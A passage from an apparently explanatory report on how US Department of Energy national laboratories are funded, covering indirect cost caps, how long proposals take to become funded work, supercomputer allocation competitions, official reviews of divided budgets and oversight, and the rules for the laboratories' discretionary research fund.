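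Universities challenged the policy, and a federal court in Massachusetts blocked it on 15 May, as the University of Maine's *Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Blocking DOE 15% F&A Cap* (2025) reports. The court struck it down on 30 June, according to *DOE Rescinds 15% Indirect Cost Cap*, a guide by the accounting firm CBH.

Meanwhile, DOE had introduced limits for other recipients of new awards, set at 15 per cent for companies and non-profits and 10 per cent for state and local governments. The Department of Energy's *Implementation of Indirect and Fringe Benefits Cost Reimbursement Limits* (2025) applies these percentages to the total award and includes employee benefits in the limit, which makes it much stricter than a 15 per cent overhead rate. A non-profit that received $100,000 to pay for staff alone could claim at most $15,000 for benefits and overhead together, leaving $85,000 for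 wages. If benefits cost 30 per cent of wages, they would come to $25,500 and exceed the limit before any overhead was counted.

Congress ended the policy in an appropriations act signed on 23 January 2026. The Department of Energy's *Indirect Cost Rates, Policy Flashes and Financial Assistance Letter* (2026) confirms that all these limits stopped applying that day. DOE must again treat negotiated rates as it did in fiscal 2024, and it may not use appropriated money to change them.

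Neither the caps nor their removal changed the overhead terms in the laboratories' contracts, because DOE's notices cover grants and other financial assistance, and DOE pays the laboratories through management and operating contracts. The caps could still have affected a laboratory's partners. According to DOE's *Indirect Percentage (%) Cap Against Total Award Fact Sheet* (2025), money for a federally funded research centre counted towards the total award, and DOE calculated the limit from that total. A non-profit that shared an award with a laboratory could therefore have claimed somewhat more for its own overhead than if the limit had been calculated from its share alone.

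## How long a proposal takes to become funded work

In two large computing competitions run by the DOE Office of Science in 2024, 205 and 266 days passed between the call for proposals and the announcement of awards, according to the office's published dates. The full wait can be longer because a scientist may already have waited months for a suitable call, and the money does not always arrive when the awards are announced.

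### From the call to a project code

In a funding call, DOE sets a subject, a budget and a series of deadlines. The DOE Office of Science's *Competitive Portfolios for Advanced Scientific Computing Research* (2024) was open only to the national laboratories. DOE's computing programme wanted each laboratory to propose a portfolio of research in mathematics, computer science and new computing technology, and planned to spend $60 million on the winners. The process had seven stages:

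1. **Letter of intent.** The laboratory describes its aims and methods in up to three pages. DOE uses the letter to find reviewers and may suggest partners. For many other calls, DOE requires a pre-application and uses it to turn away weaker ideas.
2. **Full proposal.** The laboratory sends up to 30 pages on the research, with milestones, a budget for each year and several attachments. It must state who will do each part of the work and when.
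3. **Peer review.** DOE checks that the proposal meets the rules, and experts then assess its merit.
4. **Selection.** A DOE official chooses the winners, considering the reviews and sometimes other factors, such as the balance of subjects in the programme.
5. **Field work proposal.** The laboratory formally asks DOE for the money.
6. **Work authorization.** A DOE contracting officer issues the authorization and changes the laboratory's contract. Until then, even a winning team may not begin.
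7. **Project code.** The laboratory opens an account, and scientists can charge their hours to it.

The field work proposal is much shorter than the scientific one. The form in the Department of Energy's *Sample Work Proposal* (2026) has spaces for a title, start and end dates, and the responsible managers at DOE and the laboratory. The form limits the description of the approach and expected benefits to 200 words. In the portfolio call, DOE told laboratories not to send this form with their proposals and said it would request it later from those it selected.

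The form also has a number, which DOE can copy onto the work authorization. DOE's *Sample Work Authorization* (2005) shows that number alongside the budget and reporting code. The authorization may describe the work in detail or refer to the proposal, so the proposal's wording can determine, years later, what a scientist may charge to the project.

Laboratories can also get funding without responding to a call for proposals. The DOE Office of Basic Energy Sciences' *Guide for Preparation of Review Documents* (2022) covers new and renewal proposals that the office has invited, which must be suitable for external review. Since these proposals have no common announcement date, the delay before funding is harder to measure.

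### Two computing competitions in 2024

The other competition, the DOE Office of Science's *Advancements in Artificial Intelligence for Science* (2024), was a general call that university researchers could enter directly. Its subjects included large AI models for computational science, training on private data and energy-efficient hardware. The table gives the date of each stage and the number of days since DOE issued the call.

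| Stage | Laboratory portfolios | AI for science |
|---|---|---|
| DOE issues the call | 3 January | 13 February |
| Letter of intent or pre-application due | 27 February (day 55) | 19 March (day 35) |
| DOE responds | 19 March (day 76) | 11 April (day 58) |
| Full proposal due | 30 April (day 118) | 21 May (day 98) |
| DOE announces awards | 25 September (day 266) | 5 September (day 205) |

The award dates come from the DOE Office of Science's *Office of Science Selections from Funding Opportunity Announcements* (2024) and *Department of Energy Announces $68 Million in Funding for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In both competitions, more than half the time passed after the full proposals were due, with 148 days for the portfolios and 107 for the AI projects.

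An announcement is only a rough guide to when work can start. DOE expected to make the portfolio awards in fiscal 2024, which ended five days after the announcement, so some laboratories may have had their money by then. Universities often wait longer. Hicks and Margetis (2024), in *The Proposal Life Cycle*, told applicants for nuclear physics grants that funds arrive several months after the decision. The review stages they listed before the decision take three to six months in total.

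In September 2024 Harriet Kung, then acting director of the Office of Science, said that two extra stages of security review were lengthening the time to award, according to the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2024). These checks look for risky foreign ties, and DOE had named AI as one of six sensitive technologies. DOE was extending the checks to grants, so they could also delay a laboratory's university partners.

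Later calls kept similar stages, but their pace varied. *Multi-Institutional Team Applications for HEP Detector Research and Development* (2026), a physics call from the DOE Office of Science, gave laboratories 93 days to submit full proposals, with a pre-proposal due after 30. *The Transformational AI Models Consortium* (2025), from the same office, gave them only 24 days. The second phase of the 2026 Genesis call for AI research left three weeks between letters of intent and full applications, according to MyChesCo's *$293M AI Funding Targets Breakthrough Science Challenges* (2026). DOE can evidently shorten the writing stage, though a short deadline favours teams that already have a plan.

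The rules can also change while applicants are writing. The DOE Office of Science issued *Competitive Portfolios for Advanced Scientific Computing Research* in January 2025 and later amended it to drop the requirement for a plan to promote inclusion. In the 2024 call, that plan could be up to three pages long.

### The chance of winning

More than 500 teams sent pre-applications for the AI call, and DOE funded 11 projects, or about 2 per cent. The other teams spent time on applications that won no funding. Researchers have studied this lost time in other funding systems.

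DOE tries to spare teams the work of writing full proposals by rejecting most ideas early. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Proposal and Review Process* (2024), at least three programme managers usually judge whether a pre-application is competitive, and in many computing calls they discourage the majority. Discouraged teams initially get only a standard email. They can get written feedback on request, but only after DOE announces the awards. A team discouraged on 11 April 2024 would have waited at least 147 days for that feedback.

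Proposals to the portfolio call seem to have had a much better chance of being funded. DOE had expected to make three to five awards and made nine, worth $87 million in total. Fifteen laboratories took part, and each could lead only one proposal. If all 15 led one, 60 per cent of those proposals won an award.

An individual scientist's chance was lower than that. The laboratories' proposals contained more than 60 lines of research, which DOE called thrusts. The $87 million, spread over four years, was about $22 million a year, enough for at most 43 thrusts at DOE's minimum of $500,000 a year each. The scientist also had to win a place in the laboratory's single proposal, which a division director or a manager of similar rank had to lead. The public dates do not cover this internal competition.

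### Ideas that never become proposals

The dates measure how long DOE takes to answer the proposals it receives. They cannot show how many ideas scientists dropped because no call suited the idea, or because the question would no longer be interesting by the time funding arrived.

How long a proposal takes to be funded depends partly on which subjects DOE chooses for its calls. Finkel (2024), in *Computer Science*, lists the computing programme's recent calls. In 2022, they included one on explainable AI, which tries to explain why a model produced a particular output and is close to interpretability. The AI topics listed for 2023 and early 2024 do not include explainable AI by name. A scientist with an interpretability idea in 2023 could have tried to fit it under a broader topic, such as machine learning for complex systems, or looked for a general call.

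The explainable AI topic belonged to EXPRESS, DOE's program for exploratory computing research. DOE planned to spend $10.8 million on EXPRESS projects selected in 2024, an eighth of the amount for the portfolios. Even for EXPRESS, DOE names the subjects in advance, and the new ones in 2024 included brain-inspired computing and advanced wireless networks.

Officials in the computing programme also want each proposal to start from a hypothesis that is reasonable but could plausibly be wrong. Their example of a bad hypothesis is a promise to build a better software tool. This test is sensible for a multi-million-dollar project, but it is harder to meet when the first experiments are meant to find out which questions are worth asking, as is common in interpretability. The scientist needs some early results to write a convincing proposal, but may have no project code to charge for the time it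 takes to get them.

Informal advice can be hard to get, too. In the DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Writing*, high-energy physics officials explain that while a call is open, programme managers may only clarify the instructions and cannot say whether they like an idea. They can talk more freely when no call is open. The officials count a call as open until DOE announces the awards, which took more than six months in both 2024 competitions.

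### After the award

Funding usually lasts for years. The AI projects run for three years and the portfolios for four, while some quantum computing projects that DOE selected in the same year run for five. A wait of 266 days is less alarming when it leads to four years of work, because that is about one day of waiting for every five and a half days of funding. For an idea that needed only three months of work, the same wait would be nearly three times as long as the project.

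Funding for a project's later years is not guaranteed. In the portfolio call, DOE made each year's money depend on new appropriations from Congress, progress towards the approved objectives and an annual report due 90 days before the budget year ends. The team must therefore report on its first year after about nine months. A late federal budget can also delay money for a project that is going well.

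A team that wants to change its aims should first talk to its DOE programme manager, because a new scope needs a revised authorization. The field work proposal and work authorization forms both have a space for a revision number, so an approved project can change without a new competition. A cautious team may still prefer to finish the original plan, since DOE judges progress against the approved objectives.

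In the portfolio call, DOE wanted laboratories to respond aggressively to new trends, and it asked reviewers to consider how each laboratory would add projects, modify them and end unproductive ones. A division director with a good management plan might therefore move money from a failing line of research to a better one, though the scientists on the failing line would still need a new code to charge their hours to.

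### Competitions for supercomputer time

Researchers who need a supercomputer usually have to enter another competition. The largest is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), which allocates up to 60 per cent of the time on Aurora at Argonne and Frontier at Oak Ridge, two of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Scientists at the national laboratories compete for this time with researchers from universities and companies.

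INCITE runs once a year. For 2026, researchers could submit proposals from 11 April to 16 June 2025, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2025). INCITE (2025) announced the awards on 17 November. A team that applied on the last day waited 154 days for an answer and 199 days for the 2026 machine time to begin.

Missing the deadline means a long wait. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026) gives 15 June 2026 as the next deadline. A team that had its idea on 17 June 2025, after the previous deadline, could not have started through INCITE until January 2027, more than 18 months later.

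Proposals to INCITE had better odds than those in the AI call. INCITE received 143 proposals for 2026 and chose 75 projects, or 52 per cent, after a four-month review (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, 2026). Experts judged the science, and staff at the computing centres checked whether each team was technically ready. The figures do not separate new projects from renewals, so a newcomer's chance may be different. INCITE's *Proposal Renewal Instructions* state that a team with a multiyear award must submit a renewal proposal for each further year, and that projects cannot be extended beyond the approved term.

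The awards are also very large. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* puts the expected size at 500,000 to 2 million node-hours. A node-hour is one hour's use of one of the linked computers, or nodes, that make up the machine. INCITE looks for programs that are ready to run at this scale, so a team that wants to try ten small experiments on an AI model and then decide what to do next would be a poor fit.

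The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) is a smaller annual competition run by DOE's computing programme. insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (21 November 2025) reports that it allocates 10 to 30 per cent of the time on Aurora, Frontier and two other machines. Applicants submit proposals in a single step. The Department of Energy announced on 8 July 2025 that the previous round had given more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects. The one-year awards in the 2024 round began on 1 July, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *DOE’s ALCC program awards ALCF computing time to 16 projects*. If the 2026 awards began on the same date, about 222 days passed between the call and their start.

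The directors of the two computing centres can also give out time at their discretion. INCITE and ALCC together leave roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the time on Aurora and Frontier for this and other uses. Researchers can apply at any time, and many use the time they get to adapt their programs and measure how fast they run before applying to INCITE. This route suits exploratory work much better because researchers with a new idea do not have to wait for an annual deadline. But the Oak Ridge centre's call does not state how long a decision typically takes, so the time saved is hard to estimate.

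### Free machines and paid scientists

INCITE and ALCC award computing time but not wages. DOE's shared facilities are open to researchers of any nationality or institution and allocate time through peer review (DOE Office of Science, 2024). Using them is normally free for approved open research, but a laboratory scientist still needs a sponsor to pay for every hour she works.

At the Fermilab rates used earlier, two scientists who each spent half a year on an INCITE project would cost about $390,000, while a million node-hours on Frontier would be free to the project. This favours research that uses a lot of computing per hour of labour, such as large physical simulations. An interpretability team may spend more of its time studying the results of small runs, and so gain less from free machine time.

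Computing time and research funding often come from different offices. The DOE Office of Science's *2024 ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Award* (2024) describes an ALCC project on how laser beams interact with plasma. ALCC provided the computing time, and two other DOE programmes paid for the research. Each programme decides separately, so a project like this can stall if any of them rejects it.

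Research funding and supercomputer time are also awarded on different calendars. If a laboratory had won money in the portfolio call in September 2024 and only then applied for supercomputer time, it would have waited about nine months for the next ALCC year to begin, or 15 months for the next INCITE year still open to it. Applying for both at once could have saved time, but the laboratory might have won only one. A scientist could then have a million node-hours but no charge code for the work of setting up the first run. If each application had an even chance and the decisions were independent, only one team in four would win both.

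### Why DOE asks for proposals

Officials who defend this process can point to the AI call, where hundreds of teams wanted money that could support only 11 projects, so someone had to choose among them. Outside experts may also notice a flaw that the team has missed, and finding it in a 30-page document is much cheaper than finding it after three years of work. In the portfolio call, DOE asked reviewers to judge whether applicants had recognised the likely problems and considered other approaches.

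Fairness is another argument for the review process. DOE publishes its criteria in order of importance, with scientific merit first, and looks for reviewers without conflicts of interest. It wants each reviewer's own assessment, so panels in the computing programme do not seek a consensus. Officials may also consider whether an applicant is new to DOE funding. A scientist whom no manager knows or likes therefore has at least a formal way to be heard, although the portfolio call offered little of this because it allowed only one proposal per laboratory.

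Proposals also create a public record, because DOE publishes a list of its awards with short descriptions of the projects. Taxpayers and rival scientists can see who received the money and for what purpose, but not which proposals lost, so it is hard for them to judge whether DOE chose well.

These are strong arguments when DOE is about to commit millions of dollars for several years. They are much weaker for a four-hour experiment that costs $870, and no sponsor would want a separate proposal for that. DOE can have outside review without slowing small decisions if it reviews a broad programme once and then lets the scientists choose their experiments. The portfolio call partly did this, but DOE still required milestones for each line of research before the work began.

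## What official reviews found about divided budgets and oversight

A project that wins funding gets its money in separate portions, each with its own purpose and conditions. Outside panels have complained about this since at least 1995. A 2015 commission (Glauthier and colleagues) traced the money in detail and called the problem "budget atomization". It concluded that this generally makes the laboratories less flexible, although staff at some laboratories said it was not an issue. The commission did not measure how much research time the laboratories lose as a result.

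### The same complaint for twenty years

In February 1995, a Secretary of Energy Advisory Board task force led by Robert Galvin of Motorola reported on its ten-month study of ten laboratories. *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories*, usually known as the Galvin report, describes money that arrived in "stove pipes", narrow channels that scientists could not combine. Congress or DOE sometimes funded a general research programme and then restricted what the money could buy. Many laboratories sent their budget papers to well over a hundred offices. At least 12 layers of management separated DOE's head of weapons programmes from bench scientists.

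The task force also objected to yearly budgets. It considered reselling a programme every year inefficient, and it found many unfinished facilities around the hills of Los Alamos whose funding had been lost, often when they were more than 75 per cent complete.

Galvin's group wanted to turn most of the laboratories over to one or more non-profit corporations. Congress would provide money for several years at a time in a few broad blocks, such as energy or basic research. The group expected this to make the laboratories 20 to 50 per cent more effective, but its evidence was weak. It had asked laboratory staff, who stood to gain the most freedom from the change, how much it would save, and their guesses ranged from 10 to 50 per cent.

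Around the same time, GAO found that the office DOE had created to coordinate its programmes' dealings with the laboratories had no authority to settle disputes between them.

Two more panels raised the problem in 2013. The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) covers the three weapons laboratories. According to Glauthier and colleagues, it found that these laboratories could once spend part of their weapons budget on a broad research programme, but that a growing number of budget categories and restrictions had in effect ended this freedom. The council's committee believed that the loss had reduced research and made it harder to recruit talented people.

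The damage looks less severe in another National Research Council report, from September 2013. Its committee called the science and engineering behind the weapons stockpile "healthy and vibrant" but warned of problems that could erode their quality, according to *New report reviews science and engineering quality at national security laboratories* (2013).

The second panel that year, from the National Academy of Public Administration, looked at all of DOE's laboratories. *Positioning DOE's Labs for the Future* (2013) described "thousands of 'funding buckets'" that raised administrative costs and got in the way of the laboratories' missions. The panel accepted that Congress and DOE need to see where money goes, but asked DOE to use as few buckets as possible. The think tank ITIF (2013) wanted Congress to fund broad categories and judge the laboratories by their research results.

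In 2014, a panel led by Norman Augustine, a retired head of Lockheed Martin, and Admiral Richard Mies examined how the government manages nuclear weapons work. The panel found that Congress had split the budget for renewing old weapons so heavily that no single manager controlled it. It urged Congress and DOE to simplify their controls. Senate staff tried to reduce the number of control lines in the weapons budget but failed.

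### From 26 activities to more than a thousand lines

The 2015 commission obtained figures from DOE's chief financial officer on how money is divided on its way to the laboratories. The table shows the figures for fiscal 2014, and its last column also includes money left over from earlier years.

| DOE programme | Activities named by Congress | Budget and reporting codes | Lines by site | Lines by site, all years |
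|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 70 | 321 | 1,278 | 2,369 |
| Office of Science | 26 | 253 | 1,054 | 2,120 |
| Defence cleanup | 33 | 119 | 609 | 1,292 |
| Energy efficiency and renewables | 18 | 84 | 553 | 1,253 |
| Electricity | 7 | 14 | 80 | 211 |

The Office of Science divided 26 activities into 253 budget and reporting codes, which became 1,054 lines when it split them among sites. The growth from codes to lines is largely harmless, because each code went to about four sites on average and an office that pays four laboratories needs at least four lines. The tenfold increase from activities to codes matters more because the office chose how to divide the work.

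DOE's project managers can then split each code into tasks with separate milestones and reports. The most extreme case the commission described was the programme to extend the life of the B61 nuclear bomb. Congress set one funding limit for it and NNSA used four codes, but at the next level these became almost 650 increments. This count excludes facilities and staff that the programme depended on but other parts of the weapons budget paid for.

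How hard it is to move money depends on the budget level. A laboratory can shift money between two budget and reporting codes without permission from headquarters, but it must send a request so that officials can check the shift against Congress's limits and make the change in DOE's accounts.

Moving money between the larger categories that Congress controls is much slower. The weapons budget had more than 80 of these categories. Without approval from Congress, NNSA could move only up to $5 million or 10 per cent of a category, whichever was less, so it could take at most $2 million out of a $20 million category. Approval for larger amounts took three to six months. DOE usually sent these requests in batches, which saves paperwork but may delay urgent ones.

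The commission found no evidence that these larger transfers caused trouble outside the weapons programme. They also have little to do with a small research team's daily decisions. A researcher who wants to spend $870 on a different experiment is far below a $5 million limit, but could easily be held back by a narrow task description or a milestone due next month.

Divided budgets also create work for laboratory managers. One Office of Science laboratory with several DOE sponsors kept six separate reporting systems for them. During the commission's visit to Fermilab, a laboratory director said that his budget was too inflexible to recruit a lead scientist he considered essential. Laboratories that wanted to build a large new research effort often had to combine money from several offices, sometimes adding their own discretionary research money. A laboratory that wanted to bring together work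 on AI reliability for science, energy and weapons would probably have to do the same.

### When the annual budget is late

Continuing resolutions make these divisions matter more. Before fiscal 2012, DOE could manage its money by larger categories under these stopgap laws. For that year, and again for 2014 and 2015, Congress required DOE to manage it by individual programme, project and activity. In one example from DOE staff, the number of categories rose from 30 to over 300. The White House budget office also released the Office of Science's money a quarter at a time.

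Suppose a project normally receives $1.2 million a year and a stopgap law lasts ten weeks. At an even rate, the project would get about $230,000 for that period. That might pay its staff, but the team could not order $400,000 of processors, even if the full year's budget would cover them. Stopgap laws also restrict new projects, so a team waiting for its first funding can be worse off than one with an established project.

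Glauthier and colleagues asked Congress to repeal the provision, which they said had a "hugely negative impact" on getting money to the laboratories. They did not ask Congress to lift the restrictions on new projects.

### Why the number of lines can mislead

The effects of divided budgets and oversight varied widely among laboratories. They were worse at laboratories with many sponsors, since each DOE office had its own rules and each project for an outside sponsor added another accounting code. A laboratory that worked mainly for one DOE office had fewer rules and codes to reconcile.

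Staff at several laboratories said that the Office of Science built some flexibility into its tasks and that the office for energy efficiency and renewable energy was the strictest. Yet the Office of Science divided its money more finely, with about 41 site-level lines for each activity named by Congress, compared with about 31 for the renewables office. How much a DOE manager lets scientists change within a line seems to matter more to them than the number of lines.

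The renewables office had already begun to loosen its controls. In 2014, it told its managers to double the size of projects at the laboratories and halve their number, with only one milestone a quarter. The office would decide every 12 to 18 months whether to continue each project. A team could change its methods more freely between reviews, but it would still have a strong reason to show progress on the original goal.

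The figures from the weapons programme are a poor guide to DOE's open computing research, much of which falls under the Office of Science. The B61 example may be closer to the experience of an AI team at Livermore with weapons funding than to that of a team at Berkeley Lab with a broad computing award.

### The comparison with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory

To see whether so many divisions were necessary, the commission looked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which Caltech runs for NASA. Congress controls NASA's budget in a similar way to DOE's, and NASA in practice needs its approval to move money between missions or projects. JPL officials said that the differences lay in what NASA did with its money after that:

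- NASA headquarters and JPL wrote operating plans together and adjusted them together.
- NASA gave JPL the money for a whole programme as a single sum. DOE divided money for programmes of similar size into much smaller amounts.
- NASA headquarters kept some money back for unexpected problems, so managers rarely had to move funds between projects.

NASA still checked the work. Project managers showed headquarters what they had spent and achieved, and the two sides met regularly to review progress.

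The commission's main example is confusing. JPL officials said the laboratory received about $250 million a year for the International Space Station as one budget line. But the commission also wrote that the programme's office at Johnson Space Center planned how NASA would distribute the station's money, and that NASA generally kept none of it in reserve.

Despite these muddles, it remains true that an agency can obey detailed limits from Congress without cutting a large programme into hundreds of increments. But the commission did not compare how quickly JPL and DOE's laboratories did their work, or how often they exceeded their budgets. Building a spacecraft is also quite unlike exploratory research, because the goal stays fixed for years. Charles Elachi, JPL's director at the time, was also one of the nine commissioners who made the comparison, and the Commission to Review the Effectiveness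 of the National Energy Laboratories' *Interim Report* lists Caltech among their institutions.

### What interested witnesses can prove

The commission's co-chair, Jared Cohon, testified in February 2016 that it had visited all 17 laboratories and heard 85 witnesses in public (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *DOE for the 21st Century*, 2017). Laboratory managers had an interest in lighter controls, and DOE officials also had a stake because the commission was examining their decisions.

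Witnesses like these can establish that a rule exists or that an event happened, especially when records support them, as DOE's accounts do for the number of codes. People are also more believable when they speak against their own interest. Laboratory staff had good reason to complain about budget controls, so those who saw no problem are fairly convincing.

Testimony is much weaker evidence of what caused a problem or how large it was. The director who could not recruit a scientist may have been right to blame his budget, but salaries or location could also have been obstacles. It is unclear from his account how many other directors had the same difficulty, or whether it delayed any research.

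The Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories (2015) reviewed more than 50 earlier reports on the laboratories and found "a strikingly consistent pattern of criticism". The number of reports adds less support than one might expect, because they were not independent. Later panels read the earlier reports, visited the same places and sometimes shared members. Augustine, for instance, co-chaired the 2014 panel and then served on the 2015 commission. Lockheed Martin, his former company, ran Sandia at the time.

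The commission did, however, have some independence from the laboratories. The energy secretary chose its members from a list the president's science advisers had drawn up, and Glauthier was a former deputy secretary of energy. The commissioners also blamed both sides for the loss of trust. Laboratories kept some of their actions secret from DOE, and DOE responded with more milestones and budget limits.

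### The case for closer oversight

They recommended that DOE decide what the laboratories should achieve and let the laboratories decide how. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, thought this was bad advice for the three weapons laboratories. In *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight*, POGO pointed out that these laboratories had incurred two-thirds of the financial penalties imposed across the whole laboratory system in twenty years. Livermore's alone came to more than $81 million. Sandia had illegally used public money to lobby the government, and a senator had asked the commission about 76 cases of theft at Los Alamos in a single year.

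Two-thirds is a large share, but the three laboratories now receive about half of DOE's laboratory money and do some of its most dangerous work. POGO had also argued, in *Energy Labs Feel the Heat as Their Effectiveness Is Examined*, that DOE should consolidate laboratories whose work overlaps. Still, it conceded that red tape might be hurting productivity at some laboratories, and that many of the commission's proposals would help those outside the weapons programme.

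Members of Congress were worried about accidents as well as money. In February 2014, a drum of radioactive waste burst in an underground storage site in New Mexico. The chairman of the 2016 hearing traced the incident to oversight failures that began at Los Alamos, and put its cost at $500 million. The National Research Council's study of the weapons laboratories had concluded, according to Lab Manager, that their safety and security systems no longer needed special attention, a judgment that now looks too generous.

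But thefts, lobbying and burst drums are poor reasons to divide research money into small increments. DOE can inspect how a laboratory stores waste without approving a change to a computing project. Cost overruns are a better reason, because separate budget lines help Congress notice when a programme spends more than planned. Senator Dianne Feinstein, the senior Democrat on the Senate panel that funds DOE, told the commission's leaders that its call for less oversight was a problem when NNSA had underestimated costs by billions of dollars.

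The weapons programme had some of the tightest budget controls and still went far over budget. The reviews do not establish whether the controls failed or whether Congress tightened them because of the overruns, which might otherwise have been worse. Feinstein also suggested regular meetings between lawmakers and laboratory directors, partly because DOE seldom told Congress about overruns (Bradley, 2015, *Feinstein Pitches More Congressional Meetings with Lab Directors*). Like JPL's reviews with NASA, such meetings could keep Congress informed without adding budget lines.

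### What DOE changed

DOE responded to the commission in February 2016 by listing recent and planned actions, without accepting or rejecting each of the 36 recommendations (Ambrose, 2016, *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs*). Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz agreed that oversight had become "increasingly transactional". Cherry Murray, a commissioner who by then headed the Office of Science, wanted to put some of the ideas into practice. The secretary's advisory board was more critical, and thought the commission should have compared the current system with very different ways of organising the laboratories.

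Nine months later, Glauthier (2016) reviewed progress in a letter to Moniz. DOE had reduced the number of directives under major revision from 90 to 24 that year, and each programme office had appointed one person to handle its requests for data. A new contract at SLAC, the accelerator laboratory in California, replaced some of DOE's directives with Stanford University's own policies. One weapons laboratory expected DOE's local office to carry out up to 40 per cent fewer inspections, but two other sites showed little sign of improvement in how they were inspected.

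The controls on project money had barely changed. The commission had proposed annual operating plans, in which DOE and a laboratory would agree on goals and the laboratory would gain more freedom in how to reach them. Glauthier knew of no broad area where this was happening, and he mentioned that laboratories still needed approval for spending and milestones. His main requests to Congress concerned buildings, general resources and a permanent review body, and did not include repeal of the provision on continuing resolutions.

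DOE itself was more positive. According to ACHR News' *Energy Department Releases State of the National Labs Report*, the department concluded in its first report on the state of the laboratories that they had grown stronger over the previous decade, partly because of more investment and better relations with DOE.

Some later changes follow the panels' advice. For example, the 2024 computing portfolios put several lines of research under one award. The directives that DOE rewrote in August 2026 address a complaint that dates back to the Galvin report, which counted about 30,000 requirements in the orders that applied to certain laboratories. But the directives cannot remove limits that Congress sets by law.

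Late budgets also remain a problem. A government shutdown began on 1 October 2025 and lasted 43 days, and DOE did not get its full-year budget until 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year. The reviews predate these events, but they suggest that the most exposed projects were those with their own budget codes and little money left. A laboratory can usually keep working while money remains in its contract. Ten projects sharing a remaining $1 million could all continue for several weeks, but if each has its own code, a project that has spent its portion must stop even though the laboratory still has money.

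## The discretionary research fund inside each laboratory

When narrow budgets leave no room for exploratory work, laboratory directors can pay for it from the overhead fund for Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD). A scientist who wins some of this money gets a project code without having to find a sponsor. In fiscal 2025, the 17 laboratories spent $1.01 billion on 2,648 LDRD projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026).

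Before the current programme existed, the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Department of Energy, left some research to the laboratories' discretion so that they could respond immediately to new developments. In 1977, Congress allowed the laboratories to spend "a reasonable amount" of their operating budgets on projects suggested by employees, according to the department's *Legislative History*. The programme has had its present name since 1991.

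### Where the money comes from

Each laboratory sets an LDRD rate and applies it to the cost of all its work, including work for outside sponsors, except major construction and LDRD itself. At 6 per cent, LDRD would have added about $23,100, rather than $5,388, to the price of a year of a scientist's time in the Fermilab example.

Most laboratories may legally spend up to 6 per cent of their budgets on laboratory-directed research and development (LDRD). For the three NNSA laboratories, the U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* requires DOE to set aside for LDRD between 5 and 7 per cent of the money it gives them for national security work.

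Congress has changed the maximum several times. It started at 6 per cent, was 4 per cent in fiscal 2000 and returned to 6 per cent a year later. It rose to 8 per cent in 2006 and fell back to 6 per cent in 2014.

### Why 8 per cent could buy less than 6

Before fiscal 2006, LDRD projects paid no overhead. Congress then told DOE to charge them overhead like other projects, and raised the cap on LDRD from 6 to 8 per cent so that the net level would not fall below 6 per cent. The two extra points were not enough to preserve the amount of research.

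To explain why, Glauthier and colleagues used the example of a laboratory with a research budget of $1 million and an overhead rate of 80 per cent. The table adds a second laboratory with an overhead rate of 50 per cent.

| Rule | LDRD money | Direct research at 50% overhead | Direct research at 80% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% cap, no overhead (before 2006) | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 8% cap, with overhead (from 2006) | $80,000 | $53,333 | $44,444 |
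| 6% cap, with overhead (from 2014) | $60,000 | $40,000 | $33,333 |

The higher cap buys less research whenever the overhead rate is above a third:

8 ÷ (1 + overhead rate) < 6, if the overhead rate > 33.3%

The average rates at both groups of laboratories in fiscal 2014 were well above that. The laboratory with an 80 per cent rate would have needed a cap of 10.8 per cent to buy as much research as before.

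After inflation, LDRD spending at the NNSA laboratories rose by 35 per cent between fiscal 2005 and 2007. If projects paid no overhead in 2005 and 79 per cent in 2007, the rate the commission later found, LDRD spending funded about a quarter less direct research in 2007 than in 2005. Some laboratories told the commission that charging overhead to LDRD projects had cut their LDRD work significantly. Others called the change mostly administrative, since they had always accounted for the overhead somewhere.

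Both accounts can be true. Before 2006, other projects paid for the buildings and administrators that LDRD scientists used. In the example with 80 per cent overhead, $60,000 of LDRD research came with another $48,000 of overhead, which sponsors paid but which was not reported as LDRD. The new rule made the fund's full cost visible but left less of the fund for research.

Congress later reversed part of the change. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory, Plant, and Site Directed Research and Development* (2022), a chapter of its financial handbook, cites two laws that now forbid laboratories to charge general and administrative costs to LDRD. Other overhead still applies. At Fermilab's planned rates, a year of the scientist's time would cost an LDRD project $312,879, a fifth less than the $390,230 a sponsor would pay.

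### What the fund may pay for

DOE rewrote its rules in August 2026. Under the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), projects should be relatively small, deal with forefront science relevant to DOE's missions and normally last no more than 36 months. Laboratories may not use the money to:

- replace or increase the funding of a task that DOE or another sponsor already pays for, or one on which Congress or DOE has set a specific limit;
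- start a project that will need other money to reach its technical goals, with an exception for some joint work with industry;
- pay for construction, or for its design beyond the preliminary phase;
- buy general-purpose equipment, unless the project clearly needs it and the laboratory has none available.

The ban on using LDRD money to add to a sponsor's project matters most for exploratory research. A scientist who finds something odd while testing a model for a sponsor cannot use that money to spend another month on the task. She has to propose a separate project on the finding and compete for funding.

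DOE used to review and agree to every LDRD project before work began. The 2015 commission thought this might be too costly and suggested checking a sample instead, though officials and laboratory staff said the reviews were not overly burdensome. The 2026 order goes further and no longer requires DOE's local offices to agree to individual projects. Instead, they approve a plan for the whole programme at least every five years and hold the laboratory to it. Some sites may keep the old procedure for a while because cancelling an order does not by itself change a laboratory's contract.

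### How the fund has grown

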